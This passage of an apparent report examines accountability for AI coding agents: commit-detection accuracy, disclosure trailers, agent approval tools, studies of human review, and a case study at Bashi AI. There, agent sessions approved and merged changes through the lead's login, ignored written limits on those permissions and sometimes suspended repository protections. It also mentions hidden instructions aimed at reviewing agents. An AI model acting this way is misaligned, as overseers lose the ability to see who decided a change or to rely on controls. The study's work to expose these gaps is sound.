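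Their best detector compares the words in the message and the code. Given one random agent commit and one random human commit, it rates the agent's as more agent-like 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But only 33 per cent of the commits it flagged were from agents. In 1,000 commits with 59 from agents, it would flag about 29 of those and about 59 human commits. Its weighted F1 score is still 0.92, because most commits are human and it classifies most of those correctly, so a maintainer who saw only that score would trust the flags far too much.

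The 33 per cent may be too low. Horikawa and colleagues count a commit as human if it carries no recognised AI signature and doesn't come from a known bot, so some of the false alarms could be unsigned agent work. On the other hand, they tested on agent commits from which they had removed the signatures. Developers who hide an agent's involvement may also edit its messages, which would make those commits harder to find. The researchers don't claim to know which way their labels skew the results.

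The detectors identify agents' commits mostly by their long messages. In a typical project, Claude Code's median commit message had 73 words and a person's had 10. A simple detector that used only message length and the numbers of changed lines and files did almost as well as one that used 32 measurements. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, the best detector's success at ranking Claude Code's commits above human ones fell from 86 to 60 per cent. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which read the messages and code without special training, did about as well as the ordinary detectors.

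Habits like these can change with a software update. One detector, trained on commits from June 2025, ranked Copilot's commits correctly 83 per cent of the time the next month but only 61 per cent of the time in May 2026. The rate probably fell because fewer of Copilot's messages contained its "Initial plan" line that spring. It recovered to 78 per cent by August without retraining. New agents are also hard to detect. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, the word-based detector ranked its commits correctly 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

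AgenTag's better results don't contradict these, because a pull request has a title and description to examine as well as commit messages, and Ghaleb tested it on equal amounts of human and agent work. If agents make a growing share of changes, more of a detector's flags will be right even if the detector doesn't improve. Horikawa and colleagues found that as Claude Code's signed share of the test commits grew from 0.3 to 10.8 per cent, the share of correct flags from one unchanged detector rose from 3 to 32 per cent. The detector still never found more than about 9 per cent of Claude Code's commits in any month.

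A maintainer can reasonably use such a score to decide which changes to read first, but it is poor grounds for accusing a contributor. With the best detector at the measured share, about two in three accusations would involve commits with no sign of an agent.

### What projects ask contributors to declare

If maintainers need to know which commits an agent wrote, Horikawa and colleagues advise requiring contributors to say so. A project could ask for a trailer on every commit stating whether an agent wrote it, and have an automated check reject commits without one. The check would catch people who forgot, like the mathematicians whose agents used the default settings. But it can't establish that a declaration is true, because a contributor can falsely declare that no agent was involved, and the agent's use of the contributor's account makes this hard to disprove.

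A project also has to choose the wording, and Apache's draft guidance offers several forms. A contributor who used Claude would name themselves as the author and could add "co-authored-by: Claude", which the draft treats as a note on where the code came from, not a legal claim that Claude is an author. Some contributors have proposed a separate line, "ai-assisted-by", followed by the model's name. The draft accepts both lines, but it suggests keeping "co-authored-by" for people and using "ai-assisted-by" for AI tools if a project adopts it. It also recommends an "Apache-ai" tag where AI played a significant role.

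The foundation requires none of these. Each project may choose its own form, so anyone who searches several projects for AI-assisted work has to look for every form. The proposed line has an advantage over the co-author trailer, since people also use "co-authored-by" to credit one another. Ghaleb found that 14.7 per cent of human pull requests contained a general co-author or sign-off line. If he had counted those as signs of AI, his estimate of disclosed AI use would have been about three times too high.

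Jane Doe's name remains in the author field whichever form she picks, so the maintainers know whom to ask about the change even if she forgets to mention Claude. But if she does forget, they won't know that an agent wrote it and may assume that she understands every line. The bot accounts make the agent obvious, but the maintainers may have to look elsewhere for the person who set the task.

A "Signed-off-by" line does not always show that a person stands behind the change. An agent that runs on a developer's computer may use the developer's Git settings, which can add the line automatically, so the agent could sign off a change in the developer's name before the developer has seen it. A project that relies on sign-off to show human consent therefore needs a rule that agents must not add the line, and a way to check that a person added it.

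## Agents that review and approve changes

Besides the sign-off line, an approval is the main record of a person's consent to a change in a shared project. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so maintainers who required one approval could expect a second person to have seen each change. In 2026 several companies released agents whose approvals can meet that requirement, so an approval may now show only that a change satisfied a rule.

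### What an approval used to show

Formal code review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan described a way of inspecting programs at IBM. The process had six stages, from planning to follow-up, and could take up to 3 per cent of a project's total effort, whereas reviewing a pull request is much lighter work.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) summarises later studies. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied review at Microsoft and identified four aims: finding defects, keeping to a common style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Reviewers were not especially good at finding defects, which fits the small share of comments about defects in the Microsoft sample described earlier. Another group at Microsoft called its 2015 paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, meaning deep errors of logic, and concluded that reviews mostly spread knowledge and made code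 easier to maintain.

Human approval was therefore never strong evidence that code worked, but it was better evidence that a second person knew about the change and could answer questions about it later.

When agents arrived, GitHub at first preserved the second person's role in approving changes. According to the documentation that Farrag and Saber collected, Copilot's background agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the user who assigned the task cannot approve it either. Without the second restriction, one person could request a change and also give the approval that the project requires.

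### Three products that let an agent approve

In March 2026, Anthropic said its new Code Review tool "won't approve PRs – that's still a human call", according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. By November, the company was selling an agent that approves pull requests.

Cursor's approval agent runs when someone opens or updates a pull request. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, the agent looks for the team's approval rules in files called APPROVAL_POLICY.md, which can be in the same folders as the changed files or in the folders above them. If the team also uses Cursor's bug and security reviewers, the agent waits up to about eight minutes for their results. It won't approve the change if a reviewer is still running or has found something that needs a person, but it goes ahead without a reviewer that never started. The agent can also rate the risk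 of the change. If the risk is above the team's maximum, the agent doesn't approve the change and can ask people who know the code to review it.

Cursor's *Assess PR risk and assign reviewers*, a ready-made set of instructions for an agent, sorts changes into five levels of risk. The agent approves very low-risk changes, such as corrected typos, new tests and narrow bug fixes. It also approves low-risk changes unless their correctness or ownership is unclear. A change to billing or permissions counts as medium risk, and the agent assigns up to two reviewers. At the top two levels, which include changes to infrastructure and security, it must find experts and must never approve the change itself.

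The instructions don't mention version numbers, but the agent would probably rate changing 0.1.0 to 0.1.1 as very low risk because it alters one digit. If the release wasn't ready, the agent might well miss that because the changed line wouldn't show it, though a colleague who knew the release plan might notice.

Cursor's designers also considered contributors who try to cheat, so they instructed the agent to ignore any claim in a pull request that the change is safe and to judge from the code alone. If a pull request changes the approval policy itself, the agent reviews it under the old policy or leaves the decision to a person.

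The agent can leave a fuller record than a human reviewer's click. A user posted one of its verdicts on Cursor's forum, in *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*. The verdict lists the risk as low, the bug check as passed and the security check as not run, and gives a missing comment from the bug reviewer as the reason for refusing approval. But the status mark beside a pull request can mislead, because by default it shows success once the agent has finished, whether or not the agent approved the change.

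GitHub gave Copilot a similar power in September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, which has no effect on merging. Administrators can also turn on a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot submit approvals that count towards the number the repository requires. They can limit these approvals to certain files, and GitHub cancels an approval if someone adds a commit. In a repository that requires one approval, Copilot's can be the only one.

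Anthropic's Claude Ship, released in November, covers the whole route from proposal to merge. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* describes its three parts:

- Code Review examines the pull request and posts what it finds.
- PR Steward fixes the problems, along with failed tests and conflicts with other changes, and comments on what it did and how to undo it.
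- Claude Approvals reads a policy file that the team keeps in the repository, then approves the change or sends it to a person.

A team might write a rule that lets corrections to documentation pass but requires a person to approve changes to payments. If the team has also turned on GitHub's automatic merging, a change can go from pull request to merged code without any human action, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). Anthropic advises most customers to begin in a mode where Claude Ship only observes, and warns that it "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

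Smaller companies offer much the same. With cubic's *auto approval*, a team can see what the agent would have approved before letting it give real approvals. The most permissive setting approves every change in which the reviewer found no problem.

### No, one or two human approvals

The team that makes Claude Code has published the most detailed account of how to decide when a person must review a change. Claude writes about 90 per cent of the team's code. By July 2026 Claude Tag was landing 65 per cent of the team's product pull requests, according to Willison. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post written with two colleagues, Wang (2026) says the team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) or incidents (failures in the running product).

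According to @IT's Japanese-language summary of the process, Claude tests its own work, and a second agent with no memory of the session reads the changes. After the pull request opens, several agents search for bugs, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review checks for security problems. Any unresolved finding or failed test blocks the merge. An automated classifier then assigns a risk level, which determines how many people must approve the change.

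| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that the team can switch off | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive parts such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can still send a change to a person when the risk level doesn't require one. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author, whereas an approval used to guarantee that a second person was involved.

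The team doesn't yet have a way to tighten these rules automatically if reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person involved.

### How people review agents' pull requests

Research on public projects shows how people reviewed agents' work before these products existed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted who had reviewed or commented on each agent pull request in AIDev's more popular projects. It then compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both.

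| | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, projects with both | People's pull requests, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only agents reviewed | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| A person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The last two columns suggest that human review depends more on the project than on the author, although the first suggests that people mostly ignore agents' work. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in about 30 per cent of each kind. In the remaining projects, roughly 74 per cent of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also finds a small difference, with 34.5 per cent of agents' pull requests and 30.5 per cent of people's merged without human review in an average project.

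The content of people's comments differed much more. Duma and colleagues sorted human comments with a set of text rules, which agreed with a manual check 96.5 per cent of the time. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 25.9 per cent of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 1.6 per cent on people's pull requests. The remaining comments include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so even those may not show that anyone examined the code.

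If a maintainer read a change without commenting, the study counts that change as having no recorded review. The study also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Reviewers also seem to ask agents for fewer explanations. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that questions and other attempts to understand the code make up 31 per cent of human comments on people's code but 17 per cent on agents' code. This matters for accountability because a reviewer's question is often what first makes someone justify a change. Fewer questions don't necessarily mean less work, though. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on people's code.

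Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, studied who merges agent pull requests. They reconstructed the histories of 29,585 merged or closed agent pull requests from AIDev, most of them from spring and summer 2025. For each one, they identified the account that made the first commit and the account that merged it, and classed each as an agent or a person.

Accounts classed as agents carried out only 54 merges, or 0.24 per cent of the total. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change before a bot merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review. The log doesn't show whether a person had set up automatic merging for them or an agent had decided alone, so Chung and Hassan treat 21 as the most that agents could have decided for themselves.

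That limit holds only for merges under bot accounts. The researchers recognised agents by GitHub's bot label and by words such as "copilot" in the account name, so they would have mistaken an agent using a developer's login for the developer. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech company where agents acted through people's accounts.

The same problem affects another of their results. They found that agents started at least 96 per cent of the pull requests made with Copilot, Devin and Cursor, while people started over 95 per cent of those made with Codex and Claude Code. They interpret this as a difference in how much initiative each tool takes. But the tools divide into the same two groups by whose name they put on commits, so the result may mostly reflect that difference.

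### The case for fewer human reviews

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that projects should stop requiring a person to review every change. He bases his argument on existing studies and offers no new experiment.

He first claims that agents can serve each of the aims of review at lower cost. They can read the whole program and its tests, where a person usually reads only the changed lines. They can also fix bugs, not just report them, and write explanations for colleagues. He then argues that having agents write code while people review all of it combines the weaknesses of both. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with a subtle error that a reader is unlikely to see, so people approve the code because it looks right and passes the tests. As agents write more, the review queue grows and people read more hurriedly. He would keep human approval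 for risky changes, new designs and regulated code where the law requires a named person.

Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests receiving substantial review comments rose from 16 per cent to 54 per cent after it introduced its Code Review tool, and that engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the tool's findings as wrong. It also reports that the number of pull requests merged by the Claude Code team more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40 per cent.

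The claim about knowledge is less convincing. The Claude Code team already works much as Monperrus proposes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the program, and that members ask Claude for an explanation when they need one. This helps people who know what to ask about, but reviewers used to learn of changes they would not have thought to ask about.

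### Blind spots and unread approvals

If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and suggests using several reviewers built on different models. Claude Ship, by contrast, can have Claude write, review, repair and approve the same change. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) use "closed-loop AI review" for pull requests written and reviewed by AI, though a person may also have reviewed some of them.

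In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer writing as paddo (2026) went through personal logs and found 51 occasions when a second model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. The comparison has no control, and running Claude again might have found some of the same bugs. On one pull request at Anthropic, Claude's reviewer and the agent fixing the code went through more than fifty rounds overnight, and about 59 per cent of the places the reviewer kept flagging contained code that had been there since the first round. The reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time, which also counts against Monperrus's description of agent reviews as deterministic.

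A contributor could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or other text in the code. Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this. Cursor's warning to its agent reduces the risk but works only if the agent obeys it.

Human approval is also unreliable because people approve things they haven't read. The best data concerns Claude Code's permission prompts, not pull requests. Developers approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval. But in an experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automated check stopped 89 per cent. Anthropic ran the test before making the automated check the default for many users, and paid testers may care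 less than developers working on their own code.

These results support Monperrus's view that routine human approval provides little assurance. They also raise doubts about his alternative, which depends on people judging the risky changes well. People may concentrate better on a few difficult cases than on a constant stream of easy ones, but none of these studies tested that. A reviewer who sees that Copilot has assessed a change as ready may also be tempted to agree without reading it.

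### What a falling revert rate can hide

Anthropic's revert figures are encouraging, but they don't show that removing human approvals was safe. If a team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5 per cent, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3 per cent, the share reverted would fall by 40 per cent, but the number of reverted changes would rise from 50 to 60. Anthropic reports that merges more than doubled and the share reverted fell by more than 40 per cent, so its number of reverted changes could have risen or fallen.

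The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to review. If agents divide the same work into smaller pull requests, or correct documentation more often, each pull request is less likely to need reverting. A team can repair a mistake with a new change instead of a revert, and the Claude Code team can switch off many new features without touching the code. The share also doesn't count security holes that nobody has found yet. The team also tracks incidents, which would catch some of these cases.

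The comparison doesn't separate changes that a person approved from those merged without human approval. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes Anthropic describing Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process". Better models, more tests and gradual releases could each explain part of the improvement.

Honeycomb had a less favourable result. As its merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, incidents grew roughly in proportion. The risk of each change stayed about the same, but customers faced more failures. The company no longer expects to keep the number of failures level, so it now tries to make each one easy to contain.

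### Who answers for an automatic approval

Monperrus recognises that companies and courts expect a named person to have made a decision, and that when approval is automated there may be no such person. He replies that ethical questions belong in software planning and in monitoring after release, and that agents can pass changes they are uncertain about to people. This explains where someone might catch a problem, but not who is accountable when an agent confidently approves a change that turns out to be wrong.

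Whoever wrote the policy could be held accountable. If the policy is a file in the repository, colleagues can check its history to see who allowed a certain kind of change and when. Settings outside the repository may be harder to trace to one person. On Cursor's Team plan, for example, every member can edit the approval agent, including its risk limit.

The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it". Whoever merges a small or medium change normally repairs it if it fails, though incident reviews examine the whole system rather than look for someone to blame. The rule is easy to apply when a person merges the change. In an example Anthropic gives for Claude Ship, a product manager asked Claude Tag whether anyone was already fixing a confusing page of documentation. Claude Tag opened a pull request with a correction, Code Review found no reason to block it, a documentation reviewer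 approved it, Claude Approvals passed it, and it merged that evening. The product manager could explain why the page needed attention, but had asked only whether a fix was under way and might not know why the new text said what it did.

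## One company's records compared with what its agents did

When Copilot approves a pull request under its own name, a later reader can at least see that an agent did it, but when an agent works through a person's login, its approval looks like the person's. Outsiders can't measure how often this happens because they see only the platform's records. Adam Manji, the technical lead of a financial technology start-up called Bashi AI, ran many of the company's agents and could compare the records with what the agents did. *Who Approved This?* is Manji's account of twelve weeks of work there with two engineers, from October 2026.

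### The audit and the approval rule

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accountant examines the rules and safeguards, called controls, that protect a company's information systems. The accountant judges these controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Criterion CC8.1 in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its software, among other steps. The accompanying guidance describes a process for approving changes before they take effect, and another for emergencies.

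CC8.1 doesn't specify who must approve a change. Elsewhere, the criteria state that security controls should prevent or detect failures such as the circumvention of segregation of duties. Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. Each company designs its own control to meet the criteria, and the auditor examines whether that control is suitable. In a type 2 audit, the auditor also tests whether the control worked over a period, so records of individual merges become evidence.

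Bashi AI's control required a change to pass an automated check and be approved by someone other than its author before it could enter the main branch or the version in production. GitHub can enforce the approval requirement only by comparing accounts, so the requirement is met if one account opened the pull request and a different one approved it.

### Agents under the lead's login

Manji, the lead, ran many agent sessions, some of which planned work and started others to carry it out. The sessions used Manji's GitHub account to open and merge pull requests and to approve colleagues' pull requests. They had the lead's permissions, and written instructions did not reliably stop them from using those permissions. The engineers ran agents too, on their own computers.

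After the team began working under the approval rule on 28 September, Manji's account gave the engineers' pull requests 88 approvals that still stood at the end of the study. Agent sessions submitted all of them, mostly through a small program that confirmed that the automated check had passed on the newest version and then approved the change. For some approvals, Manji had made the decision and a session passed it on. For others, Manji told a session to review the change critically and decide. Manji did not record who had made each decision, and GitHub had no field for it.

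The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged in the twelve weeks. Manji linked 657 of them to agents, through explicit markers or by inference. Manji checked 342 pull requests and found that 12 had not been opened by a session, so the inference slightly overcounted. Another 63 of the 786 came from a dependency updater, and the main results leave those out.

To find out who had acted, Manji matched GitHub's entries with commands in the saved session transcripts. If GitHub listed an approval by the lead and a transcript contained the command that submitted it, an agent had submitted it. The transcripts covered only 30 days of sessions on Manji's computer, so Manji couldn't check the engineers' approvals the same way.

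### Testing every merge

Manji then wrote a test for whether a merge had followed the approval rule. Before the merge, someone other than the author must have approved the exact version that was merged, and the required check must have passed on that same version.

The last condition catches changes that someone alters after approval. Suppose an engineer approves a pull request that changes a version number from 0.1.0 to 0.1.1, and the pull request's author then adds a commit that edits the payment code. The approval is still in the history, but the engineer gave it before the payment edit was added. The merge fails the test unless the engineer approves again.

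| Period and destination | Merges | Approved before the merge | Approved in the exact version merged | Check passed on that version | Passed the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 September | 391 | 127 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| From 3 October, main branch | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, other branches | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

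The merges in the first row came before the rule, so they did not break it. The automated check had nearly always passed, but two thirds of these merges had no earlier approval from a second account. In the five days that followed, 18 merges failed the test. Fourteen of them received approval afterwards, and four never did. In the weeks before 3 October, agent sessions sometimes suspended the repository's protections.

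The test also exposed an error in the company's log. On 1 October a script recorded that four merges had passed the required check. Three had failed it, and for the fourth no check had started before the merge. The script had read a general summary of results instead of the result of the required check. The four changes were not necessarily faulty, because the check depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day. But an auditor who relied on the log would have wrongly concluded that all four had passed.

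From 3 October, each of the 263 merges into the main branch came after an approval and a successful check, both for the version that was merged. Someone with access only to GitHub would reasonably conclude that a second person had approved every change.

### Seventy-one approvals

The transcripts make that conclusion unsafe. Here is where the valid approvals for the 263 merges came from:

| Approval from | Pull request opened from | Merges |
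|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's account, by an agent | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's account, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, with signs of an agent in the change | 57 |
| Manji's account, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, with no such signs | 14 |

The last two rows add up to 71 merges, or 27 per cent, in which the only valid approval came from an agent using the lead's account. In 57 of them, an agent had also worked on the change, but GitHub showed one person checking another's work.

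The proportion is much higher among the engineers' own pull requests. They opened 78 of the 263, and 71 of those (91 per cent) had no valid approval except an agent's. The overall figure is lower because most of the merged pull requests were opened by Manji's agents and approved by the engineers. If the lead of a three-person team normally approves colleagues' work and delegates that task to agents, nearly all of that work will be merged on agents' approvals.

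The other 192 merges cannot be counted as confirmed human approvals either, because one engineer reported using agents to review changes and there were no transcripts to check. So 71 merges are known to rest on an agent-submitted approval, and the real number could be higher.

Chung and Hassan's method of recognising agents by their accounts would have missed all of these, because the account was Manji's.

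### One merge and the five questions

In 57 merges, an agent had worked on the change and another agent submitted the approval. Using GitHub's record and the transcripts together, a reader can answer some of the five questions about such a change well and others hardly at all.

| Question | GitHub's record | What Manji's transcripts add |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the change? | The description, if its writer mentioned it | Nothing, since the engineer's sessions ran on another computer |
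| Who wrote it? | An engineer's account, with signs of an agent | Nothing about how much the engineer contributed |
| Whose account recorded it? | The engineer's for the pull request, Manji's for the approval | An agent session submitted the approval |
| Who checked it? | The automated check, and apparently Manji | A model's preliminary review, but not whether Manji read the change |
| Who decided to accept it? | Apparently Manji | Nothing |

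The fourth and fifth answers matter most to an auditor, and GitHub's version of them may be wrong. Manji may have read the change, decided to accept it and told a session to submit the approval. Or Manji may have told a session to review the change, and the session accepted it on its own judgement. GitHub's entry would be the same in both cases.

The difference matters if the change later causes a fault and a customer asks why the company accepted it. In the first history, Manji can give the reasons. In the second, Manji can explain why the session could approve changes, but the reasons for accepting this one would have to come from the session's output. Manji is responsible for the account either way, but can't say now which history applies to which merge.

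Manji could have made no decision in anywhere from zero to all 71 of the merges, so the study does not show that 71 changes went through without human approval. *Who Approved This?* states this explicitly and adds that nobody can reconstruct the decisions now.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

On 14 October, a session used the lead's account to merge seven pull requests in less than a minute. Agents had redesigned part of the product's interface and divided the work into a stack of eight pull requests. The bottom one was to be merged into the main branch, and each of the others into the branch of the one below it, so that a reviewer could look at the work one layer at a time.

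One engineer approved all eight changes between 17:05 and 17:15, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The session in charge of the work had noted a plan to fold the upper layers into the bottom one, then merge the result into the main branch after a final review. At 17:16:43 it ran a single command that merged the top seven from the top down. The first merge finished at 17:16:47 and the seventh at 17:17:45.

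Each merge added the changes from the layers above to the pull request beneath. When the command reached that pull request about ten seconds later, the engineer had approved only the earlier version, and the required check had not started on the new one. Only the top pull request passed Manji's test, because nothing had been merged into it. The checks on the other six began about 8 to 11 minutes after their merges, and all six passed.

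These merges broke no rule, since the control covered only the main and production branches. They were also less dangerous than they might seem given their speed, because the engineer had approved every layer separately and the combined work still had to pass the control on the main branch. GitHub cancelled the approval on the bottom pull request because its content had changed. The engineer approved the combined version at 17:51:59, the check ran for 25 seconds, and the merge followed at 18:06:44. Teams often integrate work this way, and a person could have written the same command.

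The history is still misleading about who acted. GitHub attributes all seven merges to Manji, although the session planned and performed them. The engineer gave the final approval, which covers 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, about 34 minutes after the layers were combined. The record doesn't show whether the engineer spent that time reading the whole change or relied on the earlier reviews.

### What the two engineers read

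Manji asked the engineers, E1 and E2 in the study, what their approvals involved. E1 rated the statement "I've read and understood every changed line" three on a scale of one to five, and explained that this meant reading a good part of each change but not all of it. E2 rated it four.

E1 also works with agents, which read the change, run the tests and draft the review. E1 reads their findings and the exact text of the review, then decides whether to post it. When E1 approves a change, GitHub stores the agents' work and E1's check and decision as one approval. This is better evidence of human judgement than the 71 approvals, because E1 describes making the decision. But someone who starts from an agent's findings may not notice what the agent missed.

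Neither engineer could reliably tell whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a change. E1 rated how well they knew this at two out of five, and E2 at three. E1 looked for clues such as a "(via Claude)" tag, but said that who had prepared the change made no difference to the review.

Both said that review helped when they tested a change against something outside it. E1 ran one new test five times on a local computer, and it failed three times, although it had passed the company's automated check. The team fixed it before merging. E2 gave the example of testing values at the edge of the permitted range, and thought that reading only the changed lines, as a model would, added little. Two people's opinions are weak evidence, but they fit Monperrus's view that agents can take over line-by-line reading. They also suggest that people are still useful for finding facts that the change doesn't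 contain.

The approval button can't record a reviewer's conditions. On 16 October, just after the study period, E1 approved two pull requests written by agents on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals. Both changes were merged through the lead's account without the fix, and E1 later proposed the fix for one of them separately.

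Some approvals involved almost no new reading. From 28 September, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the version had changed, and reviewers nearly always approved the pull request again before the merge. In 29 cases the only change was recent work brought in from the main branch. E1 said that approving again took "close to zero effort" when an update left the proposed change as it was. Requiring approval of the exact version is sensible, but it also produces approvals that are little evidence of how carefully anyone read the change.

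The other records are little help in judging how closely people read. After the rule took effect, reviewers requested changes on 5.2 per cent of pull requests, up from 2.7 per cent. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours, but that time includes waiting for automated checks and other merges, and the team changed several parts of its process in those weeks.

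### How far the findings go

The records cover one company, one repository and three people, and the period in which every merge into the main branch passed lasted only two weeks. The 27 per cent is therefore not an estimate of what happens elsewhere. The mechanism probably does apply elsewhere, because any platform that identifies people by their login will record an agent's approval under the name of the person whose login it uses.

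Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the study with Claude's help. The two engineers were answering questions from their own manager. But much of what Manji reports is unflattering, and Manji checked the result for every merge against GitHub's records instead of relying on the company's log. Outsiders can't repeat the whole analysis because the transcripts and the product's code are confidential.

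No auditor has assessed the evidence. Manji expects an auditor to examine the changes that reached production. By the end of the study, these included 43 of the 71 merges but not the six in the stack that failed the test. An auditor would probably attribute those 43 approvals to the technical lead. The auditor might also object to a single account that could approve changes, merge them and alter the protections, whether or not agents used it. The emergency process in CC8.1 may be a partial defence for the late approvals before 3 October, but it would be a weak one for changes that nobody ever approved.

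Bashi AI plans to give its agents their own identities before the audit. It also plans to disclose the approvals that agents submitted in its system description, the part of a SOC 2 report that explains how a company's systems work. Three days after the study's cutoff, agents were still using the lead's account.

The SOC 2 standard may change first. The AICPA is taking comments on revised criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). It is also consulting on the criteria for system descriptions (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects the revised criteria to cover AI. A company like Bashi AI would benefit most from clarification on whether an approval that an agent submits through a person's account can count as that person's approval.

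## Agents that edit Wikipedia

In 2026, Wikipedia editors found AI agents using some accounts. The engineers at Bashi AI could ask Manji whether a person had approved a change, but most Wikipedia editors never meet and many use pseudonyms, so they depend on whoever uses an account to explain its edits.

### How Wikipedia holds editors to account

Besides the public edit history, Wikipedia gives each account a talk page, where other editors can ask its user to explain an edit. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they can undo the edit, and administrators (volunteers with extra powers) can block the account. In Bovens's terms, the account's user is the actor and the other editors are the forum. The user doesn't have to give a real name for any of this. Editors strictly enforce a rule against revealing each other's identities, according to *TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a publication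 about Wikipedia.

English-language Wikipedia's bot policy also requires advance approval for each task a bot performs. For a program that updates version numbers in articles about software, for example, the operator files a request that states precisely what the program will do, and other editors can comment. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically experienced volunteers, usually allows a short trial in which the operator checks the edits and repairs mistakes. If the trial goes well and editors agree that the task is useful, the group approves it. The bot then edits from its own account, which must be recognisable as automated and identify the operator's account on its user page.

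A bot's operator is responsible for every edit it makes and must repair any damage. The operator must also answer questions about the bot, and should not use the bot's account to do so. A bot that edits at another user's request must normally check that user's identity in a way that is hard to fake and then name the user, usually in the edit summary.

Wikipedia's system for approving bots was designed for narrow tasks. Unsupervised bots should not even correct spelling, because a program can't account for every case in which an apparent mistake is correct. Choosing topics and writing whole articles requires far harder judgements than correcting spelling. The operator of an agent that works this way couldn't state precisely what it would do, so an application for approval would probably fail.

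### The rule on AI-written text

A separate rule covers text from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Until March 2026, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with these models barred editors only from generating new articles from scratch. Volunteers accepted a broader version on 20 March after months of debate, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change.

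The new guideline prohibits the use of language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and accept some of them after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own.
- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they follow separate guidance on translation.

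A week later, Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a version with a narrower first exception, which allowed "basic copyedits" instead of "refinements".

The first exception allows the older way of working with AI, in which a person reviews each suggestion and decides whether to use it. Outside the exceptions, a generated paragraph is unacceptable even if an editor reads it carefully and offers to take responsibility for it. Apache's draft guidance is more permissive about code. Wikipedia's rule is a content guideline, though, so editors should generally follow it, with occasional exceptions.

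A page's edit history has no field for whether a model wrote the text, so editors have to work it out. According to the guideline, some people write in a style similar to that of language models, and style alone isn't enough to justify sanctions. It advises editors to consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's core content policies and to look at the person's recent edits. Horikawa and colleagues found many false alarms in their tests on code, which suggests that this caution is wise.

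### TomWikiAssist

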